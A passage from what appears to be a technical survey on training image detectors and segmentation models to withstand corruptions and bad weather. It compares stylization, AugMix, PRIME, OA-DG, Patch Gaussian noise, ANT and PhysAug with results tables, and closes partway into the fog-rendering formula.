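Gains were much larger on Foggy Cityscapes, a version of the Cityscapes images with rendered fog at three densities, set by an attenuation coefficient $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, only 5% of the light from an object 150 metres away reaches the camera. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes without fog.

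| Training images | Clear | $\beta = 0.005$ | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Stylized only | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| Combined | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

The gain from combined training grows from 2.0 points in thin fog to 7.5 in the thickest. In the thickest fog, even the detector trained only on stylized copies beats the standard one. This makes sense because fog mostly changes an image's contrast and overall tone, which AdaIN also changes in the training images.

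The fog in Foggy Cityscapes is still synthetic, and the photographs come from the same cameras and cities. Michaelis and colleagues could not repeat the test on real fog in BDD100K because its validation set has only 13 foggy images.

### Painting-by-Numbers

Semantic segmentation datasets already contain a version of each image without any texture, namely the label mask. Kamann and Rother's augmentation, Painting-by-Numbers, fills each class in the mask with a random colour to make an image $P$, then blends it with the photograph $I$:

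$$I_{\mathrm{blended}} = \alpha P + (1-\alpha) I$$

The method blends half of the images in every batch and leaves the other half unchanged. It draws a new blend weight $\alpha$ each time, between 0.70 and 0.99 for some backbones and between 0.50 and 0.99 for others, so the photograph is often only faintly visible. It needs no paintings or style network and adds 2.5% to the training time. Both models train for the same number of steps, so extra training can't explain the results.

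The table gives mIoU for DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, with group averages calculated from the individual corruption scores. Kamann and Rother left out the strongest noise levels, as in their earlier benchmark.

| Images | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, painted | Xception-71, standard | Xception-71, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 78.6 |
| Blur | 53.5 | 54.3 | 57.8 | 54.4 |
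| Noise | 18.5 | 40.7 | 26.0 | 41.4 |
| Digital | 44.4 | 53.7 | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| Weather | 32.0 | 35.2 | 37.1 | 41.6 |

Robustness to noise improves greatly, while clean accuracy hardly changes. Robustness to blur does not improve with ResNet-50 and worsens with Xception-71. Under JPEG compression, the Xception-41 backbone's score drops from 38.5 to 15.7. Kamann and Rother explain that blur smears outlines and JPEG compression adds false ones, so relying on outlines does not help a network with either corruption. Robustness to snow barely changes.

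The range of $\alpha$ was chosen by testing on Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions. This breaks the usual rule against tuning on test data and probably inflates the noise scores a little. But the range has only two numbers to tune, and a 22-point gain is much too large to come from that alone.

Two of their side experiments show what makes the method work. When they painted half of each batch with $\alpha = 1$, which hid those photographs completely, the network segmented both photographs and painted masks well but became no more robust to corruption, apparently because it had learned two separate tasks. Painting each class in its average colour instead of a random one didn't help either, since the network could learn the typical colours.

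Kamann and Rother also replaced one class at a time with its average colour in the test images and measured the share of its pixels that the model still labelled correctly. Compared with standard training, Painting-by-Numbers raised this share from 24.5% to 78.6% for cars but lowered it from 88.9% to 51.2% for buildings, which have no typical outline.

Painting-by-Numbers works only where masks exist, so a detection dataset with nothing but boxes can't use it directly.

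### Styles from the same dataset

In *Intra-Source Style Augmentation for Improved Domain Generalization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take the style for each training image from another image in the same dataset, because paintings look very different from a street at dusk. Their method, ISSA, builds on StyleGAN2, a network that learns to generate new images resembling its training set. They first train StyleGAN2 on street scenes and freeze it, then train an encoder to find the inputs that make StyleGAN2 reproduce a given photograph.

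These inputs are a set of latent codes, which affect the whole image, and a noise map, which varies by location. If the encoder learns without restrictions, it stores all the information in the noise map, and changing the latent codes has no visible effect. Li and colleagues prevent this by replacing a random 25% of the noise map with random numbers during training. The latent codes then have to carry colour and lighting, while the noise map keeps the layout. To make a new training image, Li and colleagues combine the noise map of one photograph with the latent codes of another and reuse the first photograph's labels.

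The next table shows the mIoU of models trained on Cityscapes and tested on real bad-weather images from ACDC. HRNet is a convolutional network that keeps a high-resolution feature map throughout. StyleMix, an older method, also mixes styles between training images, but with AdaIN.

| Model | Training | Clean | Rain | Fog | Snow | Night | All ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet | Standard | 70.5 | 44.2 | 58.7 | 44.2 | 18.9 | 41.5 |
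| HRNet | StyleMix | 57.4 | 40.6 | 49.1 | 39.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 |
| HRNet | ISSA | 70.3 | 50.6 | 66.1 | 53.3 | 30.2 | 50.1 |
| SegFormer | Standard | 67.9 | 50.2 | 60.5 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 47.0 |
| SegFormer | StyleMix | 65.3 | 53.5 | 63.9 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 49.1 |
| SegFormer | ISSA | 67.5 | 55.9 | 67.5 | 53.2 | 33.2 | 52.5 |

ISSA improves results in all four real conditions, including night, although Cityscapes contains only daytime scenes. It lowers the score on clean images by less than half a point. Training on ACDC's labelled images as well would give 65.9 with HRNet and 63.6 with SegFormer, so ISSA closes about a third of the gap to those scores.

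StyleMix lowers HRNet's performance on clean images by 13 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to AdaIN distorting the scene so that the labels no longer fit. This seems to conflict with the mask results of Michaelis and colleagues, but Li and colleagues shrank the Cityscapes images to 256×512 pixels, a quarter of their normal width and height, and at that size a distortion of a few pixels can erase a pedestrian. StyleMix also harms SegFormer much less than HRNet.

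The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Li and colleagues advertise an improvement of up to 12.4 points, which matches their result for DeepLab v2, an older network that scored only 30.9 on ACDC with standard training. In a separate experiment with HRNet and the same baseline, ISSA reached 47.4 instead of 50.1 on ACDC, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. ISSA also takes much more work than AdaIN, because a developer has to train a generator and an encoder first.

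### Several paintings in one image

Ordinary AdaIN applies the texture of one painting to the whole image. Hamscher and colleagues instead divide the image into Voronoi cells by picking random points and assigning each pixel to the nearest one, then give each cell the style of a different painting. The cell borders do not follow the outlines of objects, so half a bus may look like an oil painting and the other half like a woodcut, and a sudden change of texture is no longer a sign of a change of class.

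They tested 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cells with every cell stylized. With 16 cells, they also tested giving each cell a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of being stylized. On Cityscapes, they trained DeepLabV3+ (ResNet-50) and SegFormer-B1 three times each per setting, starting from random weights so that ImageNet pretraining could not affect the comparison.

They tested on an older set of corruptions, adapted from greyscale to colour images, instead of the standard 15. The set consists of reduced contrast, uniform noise, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, and phase noise, which scrambles where patterns appear. Their robustness score is a form of retention, the average mIoU over these corruptions divided by clean mIoU. The last column gives the average corrupted mIoU, calculated by multiplying the score by clean mIoU. The stylized rows show the settings with the highest robustness scores.

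| Model | Training images | Clean mIoU | Robustness score | Corrupted mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ | Original | 74.4 | 27.08 | 20.1 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 16 cells, all stylized | 63.4 | 53.91 | 34.2 |
| SegFormer-B1 | Original | 67.8 | 32.54 | 22.1 |
| SegFormer-B1 | 4 cells, all stylized | 58.1 | 57.80 | 33.6 |

The score doubles for DeepLabV3+, but its corrupted mIoU rises by only 70%, from 20.1 to 34.2, and it loses 11 points on clean images. SegFormer gains 11.5 points under corruption and loses 9.7 on clean images. The SegFormer baseline of 32.54 is also exactly its mIoU on a texture-free version of Cityscapes in another of the paper's tables, so one of the two may be a copying error.

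Stylizing only some of the cells lowers performance on clean images much less than stylizing all of them. With 16 cells, each with a 50% chance of being stylized, DeepLabV3+ scored 71.1 on clean images, and its robustness score was closer to the fully stylized model's than to the baseline's. Against uniform noise, a 25% chance worked about as well as 100%. Against blur, only full stylization helped DeepLabV3+.

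The best number of cells depends on the network. DeepLabV3+ became more robust as the number of cells increased to 16. Using a single painting per image left its robustness score about the same and lowered its clean mIoU by 14.5 points. SegFormer did best with one or four cells.

Training on stylized images lowers performance on clean images mostly for rare classes. With 16 stylized cells, DeepLabV3+ dropped from 64.7 to 35.0 on trains, from 82.8 to 56.6 on buses, from 59.7 to 33.9 on motorcycles and from 70.6 to 52.6 on traffic lights. It lost only 2 points on cars and about 1 on roads. SegFormer lost most on motorcycles (20.5 points) and trucks (17.7). Scores for rare classes also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points for trains in the stylized DeepLabV3+, so their exact losses are uncertain.

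On PASCAL Context, a dataset of everyday photographs, full stylization lowered DeepLabV3+'s clean mIoU by 12 to 16 points. With one painting per image, the scores for sheep, boats and aeroplanes each fell by more than 20 points, and the score for bicycles fell by only 2. These results fit the idea that models rely more on texture to recognize everyday objects than street scenes, which might also explain the modest results on COCO.

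All these models were trained from scratch, so they are weaker than they would be in practice. SegFormer-B1 scores 67.8, while the smaller B0 reaches 76.3 with ImageNet weights. Hamscher and colleagues also make the stylized images before training, so the network trains on the same version of each image about 160 times. Developers wouldn't normally make either choice, and the gains from stylized images may well be smaller with pretrained weights.

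### Is less texture bias the reason?

Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who created Stylized-ImageNet, proposed that repainting makes classifiers robust because it forces them to rely on shape. Kamann and Rother designed Painting-by-Numbers around this idea. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested the idea by increasing shape bias in other ways. They trained a small ResNet on 20 ImageNet classes, each time combining ordinary photographs with a different kind of altered image, such as edge maps, which are line drawings that an edge detector makes from the photographs.

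They measured shape bias on 100 images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and counted how often the network named the shape and how often it named the texture. The last column gives accuracy averaged over the 15 standard corruptions. All the networks scored about 87% on clean images.

| Images added to the photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy under corruption |
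|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadruples the number of shape answers but slightly lowers accuracy under corruption. The most robust network has one of the weakest shape biases. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape answers and robustness is −0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero in so small a sample.

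Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong augmentation that varies the appearance of images widely while keeping them close to real photographs. They consider the increased shape bias a by-product. They also found that styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as paintings, which fits the success of ISSA.

Their evidence comes from classifiers, and segmentation depends more directly on outlines. Hamscher and colleagues do find that shape bias and robustness rise together among their stylized models, but in some of their other experiments shape bias rose with little or no gain in robustness. Training DeepLabV3+ on images with the texture smoothed away gave it a shape-bias score of 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than the 0.79 from 16 stylized cells, but brought only a minor gain in robustness. Stylizing each image with a single painting raised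 shape bias from 0.48 to 0.77 and left robustness about the same. Similarly, in Kamann and Rother's failed experiment with $\alpha = 1$, the network could segment images from shape alone but was no more robust.

Shape bias is therefore probably not the reason these methods work, though it may help against some corruptions. Developers can choose between settings by their accuracy on corrupted images and ignore shape-bias scores.

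### Settings, and signs of too much stylization

For detectors, the best-supported choice is to keep every original image, add one stylized copy of each at full AdaIN strength, and reduce the number of epochs so that the total number of updates stays the same. The expected gain is larger for a small dataset of street scenes than for a dataset like COCO.

For segmentation, Painting-by-Numbers on half of each batch needs the least computation to start with, and it is a good choice if sensor noise is the main concern. AdaIN with Voronoi cells is worth trying when blur or low contrast matters more. A reasonable first setting is 16 cells with a 50% chance of stylization each for a convolutional network, and one or four cells for a transformer. Stylizing 16 cells takes about 4 seconds per image, so it is best done before training. Enlarging small images first helps preserve shapes. Hamscher and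 colleagues stylized PASCAL Context images at 1440×1440 pixels, then shrank them to 480×480. ISSA makes sense when real weather and night driving matter most and there is time to train a generator.

Too much stylization usually shows in the scores for single classes or corruptions before it shows in the average:

- Clean accuracy falls by more points than corrupted accuracy rises, which retention alone would hide.
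- Rare classes collapse while roads and cars hold steady. Traffic lights deserve their own check, because they matter for safety and their colour carries the meaning.
- Thin objects get worse. Poles fell from 66.5 to 55.0 mIoU with 16 stylized cells, which may mean that the copies no longer match their masks.
- Scores under JPEG compression drop while scores under noise rise, as with Painting-by-Numbers on the Xception backbones.

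It also helps to draw the boxes and masks over a few dozen stylized images before training. If a person can no longer find the pedestrian inside the box, the stylization settings are too strong for that dataset.

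## Adapting classification augmentations to boxes and masks

AugMix and PRIME are two of the most effective augmentations for classifiers. Unlike stylization, they also rotate, shift or warp the image, so both need changes before they suit a detector.

### How AugMix and PRIME build a training image

AugMix uses a small set of simple edits, such as rotating the image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, left out contrast, brightness, noise, blur and other edits that overlap with the 15 test corruptions. For each training image, the method does the following:

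1. It makes three copies and applies one to three random edits to each, at random strength.
2. It averages the copies, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original, using another random weight.

If the original gets a weight of 0.6 and the three copies split the rest 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final image is 60% original, with the copies contributing 20%, 12% and 8%. A long chain of edits soon makes an image unrecognisable, while a blend stays close to the original and still varies a lot.

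The second part of AugMix is the consistency loss. The network processes the original and two such blends, which gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. With $M$ as their average, the penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{KL}[p_1 \| M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2 \| M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_3 \| M]\right)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree.

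Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, kept the random chains and the blending but replaced the hand-picked edits with three families of random transformations:

- A small random filter strengthens or weakens patterns of different fineness.
- A smooth random warp, built from sine waves, moves each pixel a little and leaves the image borders in place.
- A random colour curve changes each pixel value $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1, to $x + \sum_n \beta_n \sin(\pi n x)$, where the $\beta_n$ are random numbers.

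Within each family, they draw from the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the least predictable for a given strength and smoothness. They set the strengths by eye, as high as they could while keeping the content recognisable.

On ImageNet-C, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 38.1% of images correctly. AugMix raises this to 48.3% and PRIME to 55.0%, even though Modas and colleagues trained PRIME without the consistency loss to save compute. Clean accuracy also rises, from 76.1% to 77.5% with AugMix and 77.0% with PRIME.

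### What goes wrong with boxes and masks

Geometric edits are the most obvious problem. Rotating an image by 2 degrees moves an object that is 400 pixels from the centre by 14 pixels, and rotating it by 15 degrees moves the object by 104. Detection software can rotate the boxes along with the image, but that works only for a single edit. AugMix blends several differently edited copies with the original, so one car appears as several faint cars in different places, and no single box or mask outline fits them all.

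Colour edits can make an object disappear. In PRIME's colour curve, a wave with $n = 100$ pushes greys only 0.01 apart in opposite directions. An ImageNet photograph usually stays recognisable because its subject is large, but a distant pedestrian in a dark coat may vanish, and the label then trains the detector to find an object it can't see. Lee and colleagues consider objects with little colour variation most at risk.

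The consistency loss is also hard to transfer to detectors. A classifier makes one prediction per image, so its predictions for two versions of an image are easy to compare. Faster R-CNN proposes regions separately for each version, so a region from one may have no counterpart in the other. Segmentation models avoid this problem as long as the augmentations don't move any pixels.

### The comparison on Cityscapes-C

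Lee and colleagues measured the effect of these problems by training Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on clean Cityscapes images, using a different augmentation each time. The searched policy in the table is the version of AutoAugment for detectors. OA-Mix is the augmentation in OA-DG without the extra losses. The noise, blur, weather and digital columns are averages of the scores for single corruptions.

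| Training | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 (mPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 15.4 |
| Cutout | 42.5 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 19.6 | 24.8 | 15.7 |
| Searched policy | 42.4 | 1.1 | 13.0 | 21.5 | 23.8 | 15.8 |
| Photometric distortion | 42.7 | 2.1 | 13.2 | 23.5 | 25.3 | 16.9 |
| Stylized images | 36.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 20.7 | 25.0 | 17.2 |
| AugMix | 39.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 18.1 |
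| OA-Mix | 42.7 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 26.2 | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| OA-DG | 43.4 | 9.1 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 29.7 | 21.8 |

AugMix gains 2.7 points on corrupted images and loses 2.7 on clean ones, which Lee and colleagues attribute to unclear object locations. Its gain is smaller than on ImageNet, where classifiers don't lose clean accuracy. OA-Mix gains twice as much and loses nothing on clean images. The stylized row may come from an older paper with a weaker baseline, so it is weak evidence of how OA-Mix compares with stylization.

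Every method scores lowest on the noise corruptions. OA-DG scores 9.1 there, ten times as high as standard training but only about a fifth of its own clean score.

### How OA-Mix and OA-Loss work

OA-Mix divides the image into the labelled objects, the background and some randomly placed boxes, and applies a different random edit to each. It rotates or shifts an object only within that object's box, so the box stays correct.

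OA-Mix then blends the edited image with the original, one region at a time. The blending weight depends on a saliency score, which is the average over the object's box of a map that highlights unexpected detail. Objects that stand out clearly can take strong edits, but plain, low-contrast objects score low, so OA-Mix gives the original more weight there.

OA-Loss contains a consistency loss and a contrastive loss. Because the objects stay in place, the consistency loss can compare the class predictions for an object in the original and in the edited image, again with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For the contrastive loss, a small added network turns each region into a list of numbers $z$. The loss for region $i$ is

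$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

where each $z$ is scaled to length 1, $P_i$ is the set of regions that should resemble region $i$, and $\tau$ is a constant (0.06 for Cityscapes) that controls how sharply the loss separates similar regions from dissimilar ones. For an object, $P_i$ contains all regions of the same class. For a background region, it contains only the edited version of the same region. Two background regions may contain half a bus and part of a pedestrian, so training the network to treat them as alike would blur the difference between buses and pedestrians.

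Lee and colleagues added the parts one by one:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 15.4 |
| Random edits of the whole image | 39.9 | 16.8 |
| Separate edits for each region | 40.5 | 17.5 |
| Blending with the original, without regard to objects | 41.6 | 19.7 |
| Blending by saliency (OA-Mix) | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Consistency loss | 43.1 | 21.2 |
| Contrastive loss (OA-DG) | 43.4 | 21.8 |

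Blending with the original image, which AugMix already does, brings the largest single gain (2.2 points). Region-by-region edits, saliency and the contrastive loss together add 2.4 points on corrupted images and 2.0 on clean ones. Treating objects separately therefore helps, but it accounts for less than half of the total gain of 6.4 points under corruption.

The evidence is weaker for the two losses than for OA-Mix. Together they add only one point of mPC, and each score comes from a single run. When the contrastive loss treated all background as one class, mPC was 21.1, slightly below the 21.3 reached with object regions alone. This is consistent with the argument about background, but such small differences could be due to chance.

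OA-DG also helps YOLOv3, an older one-stage detector, but less. Clean AP rises from 34.6 to 37.2 and corrupted AP from 12.4 to 15.6. Running the trained detector takes almost no extra computation, with Faster R-CNN going from 408.7 to 409.0 billion operations per image. Training adds more computation because the detector processes both the original and the edited version of each image.

### PRIME during fine-tuning

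Yamada and Otani, in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, tested a simpler adaptation. They removed the warp from PRIME, so the boxes and masks stayed intact, and applied the other two transformations while fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on COCO and ADE20K. Both models in each comparison started from weights pretrained with PRIME, so the experiment measures the effect of using PRIME again during fine-tuning.

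| Task | Fine-tuning | Clean | Corrupted | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO boxes (AP) | Standard | 36.42 | 28.30 | 22.3% |
| COCO boxes (AP) | With PRIME | 31.47 | 24.80 | 21.2% |
| ADE20K (mIoU) | Standard | 40.64 | 28.56 | 29.7% |
| ADE20K (mIoU) | With PRIME | 40.91 | 30.56 | 25.3% |

On COCO, PRIME makes the detector worse on both clean and corrupted images, although the share of performance lost to corruption falls by a point. On ADE20K, it raises corrupted mIoU by 2 points and leaves clean mIoU about the same.

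The warp was switched off for COCO, so moved boxes can't explain the result there. The most likely cause is that the remaining edits were too strong. Yamada and Otani kept PRIME's default settings, which Modas and colleagues had chosen by looking at ImageNet photographs. COCO has many small objects, and an edit that leaves a large dog recognisable can erase a distant one. A segmentation model may be affected less because it can use the surroundings to label a damaged region and doesn't have to detect whether an object is there.

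They also left out the consistency loss. That probably matters less, since PRIME worked well on ImageNet without it. Another possibility is that COCO detectors depend more on colour and texture than segmentation models do.

Training on a mixture of edited and untouched images might recover the lost accuracy. Stylization lowered the clean AP of COCO detectors by 15 points when stylized images replaced the originals, but by less than 2 points when they were added to the originals. Yamada and Otani did not try mixing in untouched images or using a weaker PRIME, so their result shows only that the default settings are a poor choice for COCO.

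### Adding noise to patches of the image

Noise changes pixel values without moving objects, so boxes and masks can stay the same. But adding Gaussian noise to every training image tends to lower accuracy on clean images. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds the noise only inside a randomly placed square.

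They tested this on COCO with RetinaNet and a ResNet-50 backbone, training each model for 150 epochs. The noisy test images had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean AP | Clean AP, small objects | Noisy AP | Noisy AP, small objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Noise on the whole image | 29.3 | 13.1 | 26.1 | 9.9 |
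| Noise on a patch | 34.2 | 16.1 | 26.1 | 10.1 |

Training with noise on a patch of each image gives the same AP on noisy images as adding noise to the whole image. On clean images, patch noise scores 4.9 points higher than whole-image noise and one point higher than standard training.

The likely reason is how the networks use fine detail. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues added single-frequency patterns to test images and measured how classifiers trained each way responded. Classifiers trained with noise on the whole image learned to suppress fine patterns in their first layer, which removes noise but also useful edges. Those trained with noise patches let fine patterns through the early layers, but their final predictions were relatively insensitive to them. Small objects depend most on fine detail, and in the COCO test they lost the largest share of their clean AP under whole-image noise (16%,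 against 9% for large objects).

The COCO test covers only Gaussian noise, the same kind of corruption used in training, so it doesn't show whether the detector also handles snow or blur better.

### Adversarial noise and the batch split

ANT replaces Gaussian noise with noise from a generator that trains alongside the classifier. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) built the generator from four layers that treat each pixel independently. It turns random numbers into noise, which the training code scales to a fixed overall size. Training alternates between updating the generator's weights and the classifier's.

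Half of each batch stays clean. Another 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from saved earlier versions, because the classifier would otherwise forget noise it had already learned to handle. Without the saved versions, accuracy on ImageNet-C falls by about 2 points. Rusak and colleagues also restart the generator from scratch at regular intervals so that it doesn't keep producing only one kind of noise.

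A variant called ANT3x3 allows the noise at neighbouring pixels to be correlated, which produces small specks that look a little like snow. When Rusak and colleagues combine noise with stylized images, they make each batch 25% clean, 30% stylized and 45% noisy.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The last column leaves out the three noise corruptions, so it shows whether training on noise helps against other corruptions.

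| Training | Clean | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 |
| Gaussian noise, tuned | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| ANT3x3 with stylized images | 74.1 | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Plain Gaussian noise works almost as well as ANT when its strength is tuned. Rusak and colleagues found the best standard deviation to be about 0.5, which is stronger than the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). Training a generator, as ANT does, adds only 0.6 points on the non-noise corruptions.

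Rusak and colleagues tested only classifiers. The batch split may be the most useful part of their work for detectors, because it keeps enough clean images in training to preserve accuracy on them. A detector's batch often holds only a few images, so the split would have to apply over several batches.

### Do the gains spread to unseen corruptions?

Hendrycks and colleagues cite two earlier studies which found that training on one kind of corruption does little against others. In one, classifiers trained on some distortions failed on distortions they hadn't seen. In the other, classifiers trained on certain blurs failed on different blurs, and even on the same blur with different settings.

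Rusak and colleagues disagree in the case of noise, because training with tuned Gaussian noise raised their classifier's accuracy on the 12 non-noise corruptions by 4.8 points. They suggest that the earlier work on distortions used much stronger noise. They also started from a pretrained classifier and kept half of each batch clean, whereas another study with weak results trained from scratch and added noise to every image. Whether noise training helps with other corruptions plausibly depends on these choices. Even in Rusak and colleagues' study, the gain on the non-noise corruptions was less than half of the 10.2-point gain on all 15.

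There is little direct evidence for dense prediction. In *COD10K-C*, Sayem (2026) trained a small segmentation model to outline camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. The training set contained both the original images and a corrupted copy of each, with one of eight types of damage that included Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and rain. The model was scored with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the sum of the two areas. Adding the corrupted copies raised the average Dice score on corrupted images from 0.591 to 0.632, and the score on clean images stayed almost the same (0.683 and 0.685).

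These are the same eight corruption types used in the test, so the result shows that a model can learn to handle known corruptions with little compute, but not that it can handle new ones. Only the strongest of the five severity levels was new in the test, because Sayem left it out of training. Under motion blur at that level, the model scored 0.562, compared with 0.439 for SINet-v2, a larger model that scores higher on clean images. SINet-v2 was trained without corrupted images, but the two networks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on blur.

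A developer who can measure a particular camera's noise should train on that noise and test on recordings from the same camera. The average over the 12 non-noise corruptions is then the better guide to general robustness.

### PhysAug

A more recent augmentation for detectors, PhysAug, combines random filters with noise-like patterns. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *PhysAug*, base it on a model of how light travels through the atmosphere. It makes three changes to each training image:

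- A random 3×3 filter changes the whole image, to imitate light that scatters on its way to the camera.
- Wave patterns in each colour channel, multiplied by random numbers at every pixel, imitate dust and droplets.
- A small constant, at most 0.1, brightens the image to imitate haze.

None of them moves an object, and PhysAug needs no extra loss. On Cityscapes, with the same Faster R-CNN baseline scores as Lee and colleagues, PhysAug reaches 42.6 on clean images and an mPC of 22.6 on corrupted ones, slightly ahead of OA-DG's 21.8.

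That lead comes entirely from the noise corruptions. PhysAug averages 14.4 on those three and OA-DG 9.1, while on the other 12 PhysAug averages 24.5 and OA-DG 25.0. This makes sense because PhysAug multiplies a wave by random numbers at every pixel, which produces something close to sensor noise. The advantage is useful for a camera whose main problem is low light, but it disappears in fog, where PhysAug scores 35.3 and OA-DG 38.4.

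The atmospheric model seems to matter little. PhysAug still scores 22.2 without the haze term, and the difference from the full method could be due to chance. The filter also affects the whole image uniformly, so it can't produce the uneven lighting that Xu and colleagues describe. The filter alone scores 20.5 and the wave patterns alone score 20.2, so each is useful whether or not the physical justification holds.

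On the Diverse Weather Dataset, with its night, rain and fog scenes, the gain is larger:

| Training | Clear day | Clear night | Rainy dusk | Rainy night | Foggy day | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of Xu and colleagues | 50.4 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 14.6 | 33.1 | 28.6 |
| OA-DG | 55.8 | 38.0 | 33.9 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 31.8 |
| PhysAug | 60.2 | 44.9 | 41.2 | 23.1 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

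Xu and colleagues give the baseline's average as 30.2, but the four scores they list average 28.6, so PhysAug's gain is 8.9 points, not the 7.3 they report. Lee and colleagues measured 26.2 with nominally the same baseline, and OA-DG's gain over that score is 5.6 points rather than the 3.2 calculated from the table.

PhysAug also raises AP by almost 10 points on clear daytime images, the kind the detector trained on, though it adds only 0.4 on clean Cityscapes. The large daytime gain suggests that the baseline was overfitting and that PhysAug helped partly by adding variety to the training data. With PhysAug, the detector keeps 62% of its daytime AP in the four harder conditions, against 57% for the baseline, so most of the improvement in those conditions comes from better detection overall.

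### Choosing and tuning an augmentation

For a detector trained on a varied dataset such as COCO, adding noise to patches is the safest first choice because it is the only one of these methods with a measured gain on clean COCO images. For street scenes, PhysAug is the easiest to add, and OA-Mix is the better choice when fog or low contrast matters more than noise. For a segmentation model, PRIME without the warp is worth trying at its default strength.

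Whichever method a developer picks, its strength needs tuning on the new dataset. A drop in AP for small objects on clean images is a good warning sign, since those objects disappear first. Weaker edits, a larger share of the original in each blend, or more untouched images in each batch may reverse the drop. Speckle noise is a poor guide for tuning any method that adds noise, because AP on speckled images will rise with stronger noise even when the detector becomes worse at everything else. The other three extra corruptions are better for setting the strength.

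## Training on images with fog, rain, snow or darkness added

PhysAug and similar augmentations imitate bad weather only loosely. A more direct approach is to train on labelled images of the fog, rain, snow or darkness the model will be used in. Real images of this kind are scarce. In *Time to Shine*, Rothmeier, Huber and Knoll (2024) count fog in only 0.2% of BDD100K's images. The DENSE project recorded 1.4 million driving frames, 2.3% of which showed fog.

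Developers therefore make bad-weather images themselves. Rendering software starts from a labelled clear photograph and calculates what fog or rain would do to each pixel, so the boxes and masks stay valid. Generative networks learn the look of bad weather from examples. They can generate a whole scene or alter an existing photograph, but they may move or remove objects in the photograph.

Only a test on images of real weather shows whether training on synthetic weather worked. The detector in *UniDet-D* (2025) trained on 38,312 images, made up of Pascal VOC photographs and copies of them with synthetic rain, fog and snow added. Its rain test set also uses rendered streaks, so the detector could score well there just by learning the renderer's style.

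### The fog formula

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made Foggy Cityscapes with the standard optical model of daytime fog:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + L\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = \exp(-\beta\,\ell(x))$$

Here $R(x)$ is the colour of the clear scene at pixel $x$, and $L$ is the airlight, the colour of the fog. The transmission $t$ is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance $\ell$ or the attenuation coefficient $\beta$ increases, where $\beta$ sets how thick the fog is.

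At $\beta = 0.02$ per metre and a distance of 50 metres, $t$ is $\exp(-1)$, or 0.37. Suppose a car with a brightness of 0.2 stands in front of a wall with a brightness of 0.6, in fog with an airlight of 0.8. The car has an apparent brightness of 0.58 and the wall 0.73, so the contrast between them drops from 0.40 to 0.15. At 10 metres, the contrast would be 0.33. The table gives $t$ for the three densities of Foggy Cityscapes.

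| $\beta$ per metre | Visibility | $t$ at 10 m | $t$ at 50 m | $t$ at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
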